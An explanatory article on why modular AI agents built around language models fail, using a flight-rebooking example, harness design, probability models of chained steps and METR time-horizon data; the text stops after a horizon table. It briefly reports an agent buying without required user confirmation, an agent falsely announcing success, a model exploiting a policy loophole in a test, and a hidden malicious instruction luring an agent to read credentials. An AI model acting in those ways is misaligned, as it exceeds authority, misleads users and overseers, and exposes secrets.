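# How integration complexity affects the reliability of modular AI agents

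## What a modular AI agent is and what it means for one to be reliable

A modular AI agent is a computer system that uses several components to carry out a task in steps. It is an agent because it chooses an action, carries it out, observes the result and uses it to choose the next action. It is modular because its designers divided the work among components, or modules, such as a planner, a memory store and a web search tool, and wrote software to connect them. An end-to-end system instead uses one trained model to map inputs to actions, with no hand-designed stages in between. Modular design predates current AI. In 1986, Rodney Brooks described a control system for mobile robots made of stacked layers of small modules, which ran independently and exchanged only brief messages. Many newer agents consist of ordinary software built around a large language model, a program that learned to produce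 text from large amounts of text.

Each added component provides a function that the others lack, but it also has to exchange information with them, and that exchange can fail even when the component itself works. Whether this makes agents less reliable overall, and by how much, is an empirical question that requires careful definitions of "integration" and "reliable".

### An agent that rebooks a cancelled flight

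Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's morning flight from Geneva to Lisbon, and an AI agent handles the rebooking. The agent reads the notice, recalls the traveller's preferences (an aisle seat, arrival by 18:00, and approval required for any fare above €300), makes a plan, searches for seats, pays, and checks that the new booking exists.

A language model alone cannot do this, because it would answer the notice with some text and stop. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, call the software layer between a model and its environment the harness. They argue that a model becomes an agent only when the harness supplies what the model lacks, which at minimum is memory to carry information between calls and tools to act with. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools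 it may call, when checks run, how the system recovers from failures and when it may stop. In the rebooking agent, nearly everything except the model is part of the harness.

| Component | What it does in the example | What it passes on | What the receiving component relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or planner | Reads the notice and breaks the job into steps | A list of steps with limits on time and price | The limits are current and complete |
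| Memory | Keeps the traveller's preferences and a record of the steps so far | "Aisle seat, arrive by 18:00, ask above €300" | The record fits this traveller and this trip |
| Tools | Search for seats; charge the card | Flights with times and fares; a receipt | Times and prices are in a known zone and currency |
| Executor | Carries out each step through the tools and reports what happened | "Payment step complete" | "Complete" means that the airline accepted the payment |
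| Monitor | Compares the result with the plan | A pass, or a description of the mismatch | The monitor looked at the airline's own record |
| Orchestrator | Decides which component acts next, and when to retry, ask or stop | An instruction and the context for it | The reports behind the decision are complete |

An interface consists of what one component passes to another and what each side assumes about it, so the table's last column describes the interface as much as the third does. The monitor's row shows why. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes an agent's transcript from its outcome. An agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A monitor that reads only the executor's report would pass the run whether or not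 the reservation exists.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) expresses this loop mathematically. At step $t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and converts it into a representation the model can use, $x_t = enc(o_t)$. It combines this with its previous memory to form an updated memory, $h_t = u(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. The model then chooses an action, $a_t = \pi(h_t, x_t)$, which changes the environment and produces the next observation. Because each memory state builds on the last, a date that the agent misreads in the cancellation notice can stay in $h$ and affect every later search unless some component detects and corrects the error.

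Designers disagree about where one component ends and the next begins. Gertler and colleagues divide the harness alone into eight components, with separate ones for permissions and for the procedures the agent should follow. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats the loop and the management of the model's context as part of the core, and notes that harnesses differ in which other components they include. The number of components counted in a system therefore depends partly on how the person counting divides it.

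### Integration complexity

Integration complexity is the number and strength of the dependencies between components, including those nobody designed. The idea goes back at least to Herbert Simon, who in 1962 described a complex system, roughly, as "a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". For integration complexity, how the parts interact matters more than how many there are.

Some experimental support for that emphasis comes from systems engineering. Vierlboeck, Pugliese and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Complexity at the Requirements Stage*, gave 23 participants molecule-assembly tasks, reasoning that a molecule and a set of linked engineering requirements can have the same structure when drawn as a network. They then compared the time people needed with several measures of that structure. Density, the share of possible links that actually exist, did not predict the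 time. Measures that reflect how the links are arranged did, with correlations above 0.95. One of these is graph energy. To calculate it, one writes the network as a matrix of links, finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ (numbers that summarise the pattern of connections) and adds up their absolute values:

$$E = \sum_i |\lambda_i|$$

Four components connected in a line have the same density as four arranged as a hub with three spokes, because both have three of six possible links. Their graph energies differ, at about 4.47 for the line and 3.46 for the hub. Neither energy value measures reliability, since the experiment measured the human effort of putting things together and never tested whether the finished thing worked. Any such measure also leaves out dependencies that are missing from the drawing.

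Task length, task difficulty and the number of components tend to rise along with integration complexity, but the rebooking agent shows that each can rise without it. If the traveller has four companions, the task gets longer, but the agent sends the extra searches and payments through the same links. A sold-out holiday weekend makes the task harder without changing anything inside the agent. A log that records every step and sends nothing back adds a component but hardly any dependency. Integration complexity can also rise while the other three stay the same. If the designer changes the monitor so that it looks up the correct booking in the same memory that the planner uses, a wrong date in that memory can spoil both the booking and the check on it.

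### Reliability

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing, over a given length of time and in given conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) explains why this definition is hard to apply to agents. Nobody can list in advance the websites, tools and requests that an agent will meet, and the software around it keeps changing, so the conditions can't be fully specified. "Failure" is also ambiguous. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, even though its solution was better for the user.

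Rabanser and colleagues instead propose what they call a working operationalization, a set of properties that researchers can measure now while the formal theory is still being developed. They draw four dimensions of reliability from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. In their tests of 15 models, these dimensions improved far less than accuracy did.

Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. For example, an airline service agent is inconsistent if it approves a refund request on three attempts out of five and refuses it on the other two. Consistency also covers the steps the agent takes and the resources it uses, so a rebooking agent that needs three tool calls on one run and 47 on the next is inconsistent even if it finds a seat both times. Robustness is whether performance holds up when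 conditions change, for example when the search tool times out, the airline's system starts writing dates in another format, or the traveller words the request differently.

Predictability is whether anyone can tell in advance when the agent will fail. In practice, the test is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its record. If it reports 90% confidence but is right 55% of the time, the traveller cannot use the number to decide which bookings to check. Safety is defined narrowly here as keeping the harm from a failure within bounds. That harm can range from a middle seat instead of an aisle seat to a cancelled return flight. Rabanser and colleagues also count broken rules that do no damage, such as skipping an identity check for a caller who turns out to be the right person.

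An agent can do well on average and badly on all of this. Imagine two rebooking agents that each succeed on 90 of 100 cancellations. One always fails on the ten trips that include an infant, and each time it stops before paying and asks the traveller to phone the airline. The other fails on ten trips that nobody can identify beforehand, announces success every time, and now and then pays twice. Their success rates are identical, but a traveller could leave the first agent to work alone and would have to check every booking by the second. (One could even argue that the first agent's refusals are not failures. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person.)

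Repetition makes the difference larger. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, since $0.75^3 \approx 0.42$. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, independent of the others. If the agent instead fails only on one kind of trip, a traveller who never takes that kind of trip would see no failures.

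### Component failure, interaction failure and unintended behaviour

A component failure occurs when one component does not do its job, as when the flight search crashes or the model misreads the date in the notice. An interaction failure occurs when every component does what its designer specified but the combination still produces the wrong result.

Suppose the traveller's 18:00 deadline is for a video call with the Geneva office, and memory stores it in Geneva time. The search tool correctly returns a flight that lands at 17:30, Lisbon time. The planner compares the two numbers, as its designer intended, and picks the flight. The executor pays for it, and the monitor confirms that the booking matches the plan. Lisbon is an hour behind Geneva, so the traveller lands half an hour after the call starts.

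Pan and colleagues give an example from industrial maintenance. An assistant retrieves a procedure that a newer one has replaced, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and takes a wrong action. No part of the system, examined separately, seems to have failed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes from earlier work on accidents of this type that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. Whether a failure counts as a component failure depends on who wrote the specifications. If the planner's specification had required it to convert time zones, the missed call would be an ordinary planner fault, and two analysts who read the same record could classify the failure differently.

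Unintended behaviour is an action that nobody asked for. Rabanser and colleagues cite a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user confirmation it was supposed to obtain. The term describes an effect, whereas component failure and interaction failure describe causes, so a single event can fall under two headings. Suppose the payment goes through but the receipt is lost on the way back. The executor follows its instructions for a missing receipt, tries again and buys a second ticket, so an interaction failure has led to unintended behaviour. The model can also choose an unauthorised action while every interface works as designed. Gertler and colleagues make the related point that an agent may do something destructive inside an intact sandbox, because the sandbox restricts what software can reach, while permission rules are meant to prevent destructive actions within it.

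### What the evidence has to separate

Agents with many interdependent components probably fail more often than simple ones. The components might be the cause, through interfaces like the ones above, but developers also add components because a task is difficult, and difficult tasks fail more often whatever the design. For example, a trip with three connections and two airlines calls for a planner, and it would go wrong fairly often with or without one. Some components also exist to catch errors. A monitor that converted time zones would add dependencies to the rebooking agent and make it more reliable.

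The cleanest test would keep the model and the task fixed and change only the connections between components, but few studies come close to this. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison in which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 2% of 50 programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another. The surrounding software evidently matters, but they caution that the comparison did not equalise computing effort, and two complete harnesses differ in far more than their integration. Rabanser and colleagues used a single harness for each of their two sets of tasks, so their results compare models and do not show the effect of integration. Many studies also record too little detail to show this effect. *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis in which more than 66% of studies relied almost exclusively on accuracy or success rates, which show that an agent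 failed but not where.

Other kinds of evidence fill part of the gap. Theory can predict how failures combine under stated assumptions, but it cannot establish that real agents satisfy them. Controlled experiments can identify causes, particularly when researchers remove one component (an ablation) or introduce an error on purpose (fault injection), but they cover a narrow range of tasks. Collections of failures and incident reports show which mechanisms occur in practice, but rarely how often, because nobody recorded how many tasks succeeded. Pan and colleagues use such narratives to classify causes and do not calculate rates from them. They can calculate rates for self-driving cars because the companies reported the miles driven.

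A detailed case report can trace one error from component to component, which an average cannot show, but it describes only one system on one occasion. Developers' own practice is weaker evidence. It shows which failures were serious enough to fix, and sometimes how an agent performed before and after the fix, though developers usually made several other changes in the same period.

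## Why planning and adapting take several dependent components

Something can go wrong at every interface in the rebooking agent, so a designer needs a good reason to have so many. The usual reason is that an agent working over many steps in a changing world has to do several different jobs, each of which uses the results of the others. This is a strong argument that the jobs are necessary but a weaker one for giving each job its own component. Researchers in both robotics and machine learning have rejected the inference from separate jobs to separate components.

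### What the task demands

The agent never sees the whole situation. It sees a cancellation notice, some search results and perhaps a receipt, and has to infer the rest. Engineers call this state estimation. A standard method keeps a belief $b(s)$, the probability that the world is in state $s$, and revises it after each action $a$ and observation $o$:

$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

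The sum predicts where the action would have led, and the first factor favours the states that best explain what the agent then observed.

Suppose the agent sends a payment and gets no reply. Assume for illustration that 95% of payments go through, 2% of successful payments lose their receipt, and 60% of failed payments produce no message. The probability that the airline has the money is then $0.95 \times 0.02 / (0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.60)$, or about 39%. Paying again would have a two-in-five chance of buying a second ticket, so the agent should look up the booking first. The action $a$ appears in both parts of the formula, so the estimate depends on an accurate report from the executor. If the executor never reports that it sent the payment, the agent will conclude that the traveller has no ticket.

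An agent needs to plan when its actions have delayed consequences. Cancelling the old ticket before buying the new one may look harmless, but it can leave the traveller with neither. An agent that only reacts to its latest observation cannot foresee this. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) lists this short-sightedness among the typical failures of purely reactive designs, along with cases where the same observation calls for different actions because of something the agent cannot see. Designs that search for a plan using a model of the world can fail when the plan goes out of date, the model leaves something out, or planning takes longer than the situation allows.

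A planning agent therefore also needs a monitor that detects when the plan no longer fits, and a way to replan. Replanning after every change would be wasteful, since fares move by a few euros all day. In the belief-desire-intention model, an older approach to agent design, the agent commits to a plan while certain conditions hold and reconsiders it when they change. This reduces replanning but adds a dependency, because the monitor needs a list of the facts the plan relies on.

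Long tasks also need memory, which a model lacks between calls, and acting on the world takes tools and an executor. All these jobs form loops. Suppose the planner requests only direct flights, and the search tool correctly finds none that arrives by 18:00. Memory stores this as "no flights available". An hour later, the planner reads the note and ends the search, although a connection through Madrid would have worked. The planner's own choice limited what the agent observed, but the result came back to the planner as a general fact. An error in a loop can return to the stage where it began and affect the next decision there, whereas an error in a one-way pipeline affects only later stages.

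Not every task needs such loops. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) mentions Agentless, a system that repairs software in a fixed sequence: it locates the fault, writes a repair and validates it. Its developers reported results competitive with looping agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems. A fixed sequence can work when the designer knows the steps in advance. The functional argument applies to tasks where the right next step depends on the result of the previous one.

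### Architectures that divide the work

The robot Shakey, developed at the Stanford Research Institute between 1966 and 1972, already had most of this structure. It moved among rooms and pushed blocks. Its software turned camera images and other sensor readings into logical statements about where things were, and the planner STRIPS searched for actions that would make a goal statement true. STRIPS described each action by its preconditions and the facts it would add or delete. Pushing a box through a doorway, for example, required the robot to be next to the box, added the fact that the box was in the new room, and deleted the fact that it was in the old one. A separate program carried out the plan and checked its conditions along the way, so that it could repeat a failed step. Because STRIPS relied entirely on the stored statements, it could produce a logically valid plan that started from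 the wrong place if the wheels had slipped and the stored position was wrong.

Planning of this kind was too slow to steer a moving robot. Later designers split the software by speed, with fast reactions at the bottom, a slow planner at the top and often a middle layer that turned each step of the plan into a sequence of simpler behaviours. NASA's Remote Agent, which controlled a spacecraft in 1999, also combined a planner with a separate executive. Nowaczyk considers such hybrids the most practical template for current agents, but says their failures usually come from coordination between layers, for example when it is unclear which has authority, rather than from one layer alone. He gives no failure counts to support this judgement.

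Psychologists and computer scientists developed cognitive architectures, a related family of designs, partly to model human thought. Soar, which dates from the 1980s, stores its knowledge of how to act as rules, such as "if the temperature is below 70° and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace". Its working memory holds current perceptions and goals, while other memories hold facts and past episodes. In each cycle, some rules propose and rank possible actions, Soar selects the best one, and further rules carry it out. If no action is valid, or several tie, Soar creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse. ACT-R, which John Anderson and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has separate modules for functions such as vision, movement and memory. These modules can affect one another only through buffers, each of which holds one small item at a time.

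Such systems have become less popular in AI over the last few decades. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) attribute this partly to the many rules people had to write for them, and partly to the fact that they could only handle situations that logical statements can describe. They propose keeping the architecture but replacing most of the rules with a language model. In their framework, working memory is a data structure that persists between calls to the model. The software builds each prompt from part of this memory and converts the model's answer back into entries in it. The agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it, then repeats the cycle.

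The framework fits different kinds of agents. SayCan, a kitchen robot, chooses among 551 fixed skills, such as finding an apple. It scores each skill by combining a language model's estimate of whether it would be useful with a learned estimate of whether it is feasible in the current situation. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, writes its own skills as computer code, stores those that work in a library and builds new skills from old ones. It did better with this library than without it. But as the library grows, more skills depend on earlier ones, and a fault in an early skill can affect every later skill that calls it. Sumers and colleagues consider it significantly riskier for an agent to write new procedures than to store new facts, because procedures can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions.

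This history shows that designers working with very different technology repeatedly chose similar divisions. It is weaker evidence that the division is necessary, because later designers knew the earlier work and Sumers and colleagues deliberately borrowed from it.

### Simon's argument for nearly separable parts

Dividing a system also has a benefit unrelated to planning. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that complex systems arise much faster when they consist of stable parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of about 1,000 pieces each and are often interrupted by phone calls. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora makes stable units of ten pieces, combines ten units into a larger one, and combines ten of those into a watch.

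If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each piece added, Tempus completes a watch in only $0.99^{1000}$ of his attempts, or about four in 100,000. Hora completes a unit in $0.99^{10}$ of his, or about 90%. He has to assemble 111 units per watch, but an interruption costs him about five pieces' work instead of 100. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long. (His shortcut charges Hora five pieces' work for every attempt, although a successful one takes ten. An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives a factor of about 2,000.)

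Another of Simon's examples is closer to what a monitor does. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so opening it by blind trial takes about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500, because the dials can be solved one at a time. An agent that confirms the outbound flight before it arranges the return has a similar advantage, provided that the confirmation is correct. A false confirmation, like a click at the wrong setting, would lead the agent to keep the error and move on to the next step.

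Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Heat flows quickly between neighbouring cubicles in the same room and slowly between cubicles in different rooms. In the short run, each room therefore settles to its own temperature almost independently of the others. In the long run, the rooms affect one another only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the whole building. An engineer working on such a system could test each component mostly by itself and summarise the rest of the system in a few numbers.

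Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems have this property, although he thought it common in nature. One exception he gave is consumption in an economy, which has strong links to most other sectors and so does not fit neatly into a division by industry.

Working memory occupies a similar position in a language-model agent. Sumers and colleagues describe it as the central hub that connects the components. In the rebooking agent, near-separability fails in both ways. The planner, the search tool and the monitor may all read or write the same record, which links them strongly even if the designer drew them as separate boxes. Their influence on one another is also hard to summarise, because a single wrong digit in a date can change the entire plan, whereas one warm cubicle has little effect on a room's average temperature.

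Another limit of the watchmaker argument is that it is only about how long a watch takes to assemble, not whether Hora's watches keep better time.

### Robots without a central planner

Brooks objected to the central planner and world model that Shakey depended on. In his subsumption architecture, the lowest layer avoids obstacles, a second makes the robot wander, and a third makes it explore. All of them receive sensor signals directly and run at the same time. Each layer consists of small finite-state machines, and a higher layer can block or replace the signals of a lower one. No component holds a complete map or controls the robot's overall behavior.

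Brooks's reason was that "the world is its own best model". A robot that senses a chair in front of it doesn't need a stored record of where the chair is, so it cannot act on an outdated one. The method also suits gradual construction, because the builder can test the obstacle-avoidance layer until it works before adding a wandering layer. Two robots built this way, Genghis, which walked on six legs, and Herbert, which collected soda cans, coped in real time with changing surroundings that had given planning robots trouble.

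Subsumption robots are good evidence that competent behaviour does not always need a planner, but poor evidence against using several components, because they have many components and depend on the signals between them. Designers struggled to work out which layer should override which, and the robots' lack of memory and symbols made mapping, learning complex actions and understanding language harder.

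The rebooking agent shows where Brooks's principle applies. The agent can check with the airline at any time whether a reservation exists, and the airline's answer is better than a note in memory. But the traveller's €300 limit is not on the airline's website, so the agent has to remember it. The agent also cannot learn about a non-refundable fare by buying it and seeing what happens. It has to predict the consequence before it acts, which takes at least a small model of the world.

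### One trained model in place of designed stages

End-to-end learning removes the divisions between stages. Its supporters point out that a designed interface limits what one stage can pass to the next. A car's perception stage might send the planner each vehicle's position and speed but leave out that one driver is looking over her shoulder. Engineers may also improve each stage on its own measure, such as the share of vehicles it detects, without making the car drive better. If one model learns the whole task from examples, training can determine which information matters.

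In a well-known 2016 demonstration, NVIDIA engineers used recordings of human drivers to train a neural network to turn images from a forward-facing camera into steering commands. Nobody labelled the lane markings or wrote rules for following them. In 2024, Waymo researchers described EMMA, a model that plans paths directly from camera images and can also identify objects and road layout. They acknowledged that it could process only a few image frames, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computation.

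The argument for designed stages is that they make failures easier to trace. If a car with separate stages brakes for no reason, engineers can check whether the perception stage reported an obstacle that wasn't there. With a single network, they see only an image and a braking command, and have to find the cause by other means. Nowaczyk argues more broadly that reliability is "first and foremost, an architectural property", because separate components keep faults within known boundaries and give designers places to put checks. He supports this with design reasoning and a worked example, a diagnosis agent for a fleet of electric vehicles that must simulate an action before carrying it out. Neither can establish how often faults stay within those boundaries.

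The two positions overlap, because a system can have visible stages and still be trained as a whole. UniAD, a driving system presented in 2023, has recognisable parts for perception, prediction and planning, but trains them together so that each part adapts to support planning. Engineers can still inspect the output of the perception part, but they cannot replace that part and expect the others to work as before.

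Designers of language-model agents face the same choice with images. In the modular version, one model describes a web page in words and a second model reasons about the description. In the other version, a multimodal model takes in the image directly. According to Sumers and colleagues, using a multimodal model avoids losing information when the image is put into words, but it ties perception to reasoning, which makes the agent more specific to its domain and harder to update.

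### What models have absorbed and what remains outside

Models now do some jobs that the harness once did. In the opinion essay *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, McAteer (2026) traces this change back to ReAct, a 2022 technique in which developers prompted a model to alternate between reasoning and acting. Later models learned to reason during training. McAteer expects models to keep taking over the harness's jobs while engineers delete the parts no longer needed.

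A model can take over part of a harness component's work or make the component unnecessary. Long tasks can exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the earlier steps have to be summarised. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) reports that the models it tested under Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, were trained to work across several context windows, including writing the summary, but the harness still starts the process at about 90% of capacity. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes how harnesses encode assumptions about what a model can't do alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so the company's engineers made the harness reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets became useless.

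Permissions, isolation and records have moved much less. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains the difference by what each measure can enforce. It describes an instruction in a project file as only a preference, a permission rule as a control, and a sandbox as a boundary that the operating system maintains. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can only read files by default and needs the user's approval to edit them or run commands. In its sandbox, the agent can instead work within preset boundaries without constant approval.

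These functions are useful because they are separate from the model. A rule in the model's context works only if the model follows it, which it may have failed to do. Anthropic had this problem in an earlier version of its hosted agents, which ran the code Claude wrote in the same container, or isolated software environment, that held the access credentials. A malicious instruction hidden in the agent's input only had to get the model to read them. The engineers considered narrowing what the credentials allowed, but that would have assumed the model could do nothing harmful with the narrower credentials. Instead, they moved the credentials to where code in the container couldn't reach them.

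Storing records separately also helps sessions survive failures. In the earlier version, the session log was in that same container, so engineers lost the session if the container failed. From outside, they couldn't tell whether the cause of a problem was a harness bug, a dropped network packet or a dead container. Anthropic now stores the log separately, so a new harness can read it and resume after a crash. The company reports faster first responses since the redesign but gives no failure rates from before and after it.

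Barbaste and colleagues found a similar pattern in the source code of eleven agent harnesses, ten of them mainly for programming. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines, one tool and no orchestration. Its developers report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times larger. Each system's developers measured their own scores, with different models and on different dates, so the scores cannot show that the extra code contributes nothing to success, but they suggest that a capable model needs little code around it to complete many programming tasks. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the larger systems mainly add safety, recovery from failure, cost control and ways to extend the agent, most of which a success rate would not measure.

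When a model absorbs a component, the agent has fewer interfaces, and so fewer places where two components can make incompatible assumptions. If a multimodal model reads the departure board itself, no caption can leave out the platform number. But the plan still depends on what the model perceived, and mistakes can be harder to find. If a separate captioning model wrote 08:30 for a train that leaves at 18:30, an engineer could find the mistake in the log. When a single model misreads the board, there may be no intermediate text to check, and the computation that produced the error is spread over billions of parameters that people cannot read as rules.

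Training can also create dependencies that nobody designed. For example, Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early because the amount of text in its context window affected whether it judged the task complete. The harness can then come to depend on such habits. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* reports that improvements designed around one model often weaken or disappear with a newer one, and sometimes make the newer model perform worse. The resets were harmless when they became unnecessary, but Anthropic's engineers discovered this only by running the old harness with the new model.

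## How the probability of success falls along a chain of components

Removing an interface removes one place where an agent can fail, and people often expect this to matter a great deal because of a short calculation. Suppose the rebooking agent needs ten steps, from reading the notice to confirming the seat, and each step succeeds 95% of the time. If all ten must succeed and failures are independent, the agent succeeds with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.599$. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Lyzr, uses the same calculation to show that an agent with a 99% success rate per step completes 100 steps only 36.6% of the time.

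The arithmetic is correct, but it describes a real agent only if its assumptions hold, and they can fail in either direction.

### The product rule and its assumptions

Let $S_i$ be the event that step $i$ succeeds. The probability that all $n$ steps succeed is

$$P(S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_n) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\cdots P(S_n \mid S_1, \dots, S_{n-1})$$

In any chain, the probability that all $n$ steps succeed is the product of each step's chance of succeeding given that all the earlier ones did. If the steps are independent, the earlier steps don't affect that chance, so each factor is the step's own success rate $p_i$. If every step also has the same rate $p$, the product is $p^n$.

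The formula can overestimate a chain's reliability when the success rates put into it come from testing each component alone. A developer who tests the planner on tidy inputs might measure 0.95. Inside the agent, the planner works with whatever the memory and search tool pass to it, and it may do worse even when both have worked correctly. If every step's rate drops to 0.90 for this reason, the chain succeeds only 35% of the time.

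Assuming independence can also be too pessimistic, because failures often coincide. Suppose 5% of cancellation notices use a layout that makes every step fail, and nothing else goes wrong. Each step then succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole chain. If half of each step's failures come from the layout and the other half are independent, the chain succeeds about 75% of the time. At the other extreme, each of the ten steps might fail on a different 5% of trips, leaving only 50% without a failure. Ten steps that each succeed on 95% of trips can therefore give a success rate anywhere from 50% to 95%, and the 59.9% predicted by assuming independence is near the bottom of that range.

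### Why shared failures weaken redundancy

A chain succeeds more often when its components' failures coincide, but backup components become less useful. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of wrong bookings. If their misses are independent, both miss a wrong booking 1% of the time. If they miss the same bookings, both miss a wrong booking 10% of the time, and the second checker adds nothing.

Voting has the same weakness. Patel and colleagues propose running each small step several times, on several language models, and taking the majority answer. With five voters that are each wrong 5% of the time, the chance that at least three are wrong is

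$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{5-k} \approx 0.001$$

This result assumes that the voters err independently, which Patel and colleagues justify by the use of different random seeds and sampling settings. That is weak support when the same model votes more than once, since a new seed changes which answer the model happens to produce but not what it learned in training. If an airline writes 5 June as 05/06, and all five voters read it as 6 May, the vote is unanimous and wrong. Should such cases make up 4% of the total, voting cannot bring the error rate below 4%, however many voters take part. (The paper also considers correlated errors, but its most striking figures rest on independence.)

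### Checking and retrying

The product rule treats every failed step as final. An agent that can notice a failure and try again does better. If a checker catches a share $c$ of failures, and the agent gets one retry with the same chance of success $p$, the step's success rate becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,c\,p$$

If a checker catches 80% of failures and each caught failure is retried once, a step's probability of success rises from 0.95 to 0.988, and a ten-step chain's rises from 0.599 to 0.886. A checker that catches only 20% of failures raises the chain's probability to 0.661. Even a perfect checker raises it only to 0.975, because the retry sometimes fails too.

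Results from a travel-planning test suggest that checking an agent's plans can greatly improve its success rate. In *TravelPlanner*, an agent has to satisfy many constraints at once, such as a budget and a set of dates. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, reports that GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and the best combination of such models with external verifiers and critics reached about 65%. A formal verifier checks each constraint by rule, so it is unlikely to repeat the model's own misreading of a plan. However, it can't check a constraint that no one has defined exactly, such as "a convenient flight".

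The formula also assumes that the retry is independent of the first attempt. If the wrong date is in memory, the second attempt will read it again. If half of the failures that the 80% checker catches are certain to recur, the probability of success is only 0.969 for the step and 0.730 for the chain.

Finally, the formula assumes that the checker raises no false alarms. Suppose it also rejects a share $f$ of correct results, and the agent discards each rejected result and accepts whatever the retry produces. The success rate is then

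$$p' = p + p(1-p)(c - f)$$

The checker helps only if it flags wrong results more often than it flags right ones. With $c = 0.8$, raising $f$ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the chain's probability of success from 0.886 to 0.845 and raises the average number of retries per ten steps from 0.4 to 1.35. Most of those retries repeat work that was already correct, and repeating a payment buys a second ticket. A more cautious agent could stop and phone the traveller at every alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the length of the chain, just as the chance of a failure does. Even if all ten steps were correct, the agent would finish without a needless call only $0.9^{10}$ of the time, or 35%.

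### The half-life model

Testing the product rule on real agents is difficult, because few tasks divide into steps that anyone can count. Researchers often use the length of a task instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. It fits a curve to each agent's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

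Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is $h \cdot (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. Both horizons measure task difficulty in human time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually take several times less time than people on the tasks they complete.

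Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simpler curve. In Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has come. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance with half-life $h$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This is the product rule with time in place of steps. It explains a puzzle Ord raises, why an agent that can do an eight-hour task cannot do a 16-hour one by doing two eight-hour tasks in a row. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing each half, it has a 25% chance of completing both. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, and the result is the same whether an hour's work counts as one task or six ten-minute ones.

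The model can be tested against METR's data. Setting $S(t) = 0.8$ gives $t = h \log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.32h$, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The same calculation for 99% gives about a seventieth. When Ord wrote, the best model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of 0.25 close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

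### METR's 50% and 80% horizons

Later models fit less well.

| Model | METR's task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original, 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | Original, 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original, 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Enlarged, March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
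| Claude Mythos Preview | Enlarged, May 2026 | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |
| Constant hazard | | $h$ | $0.32h$ | 0.32 |

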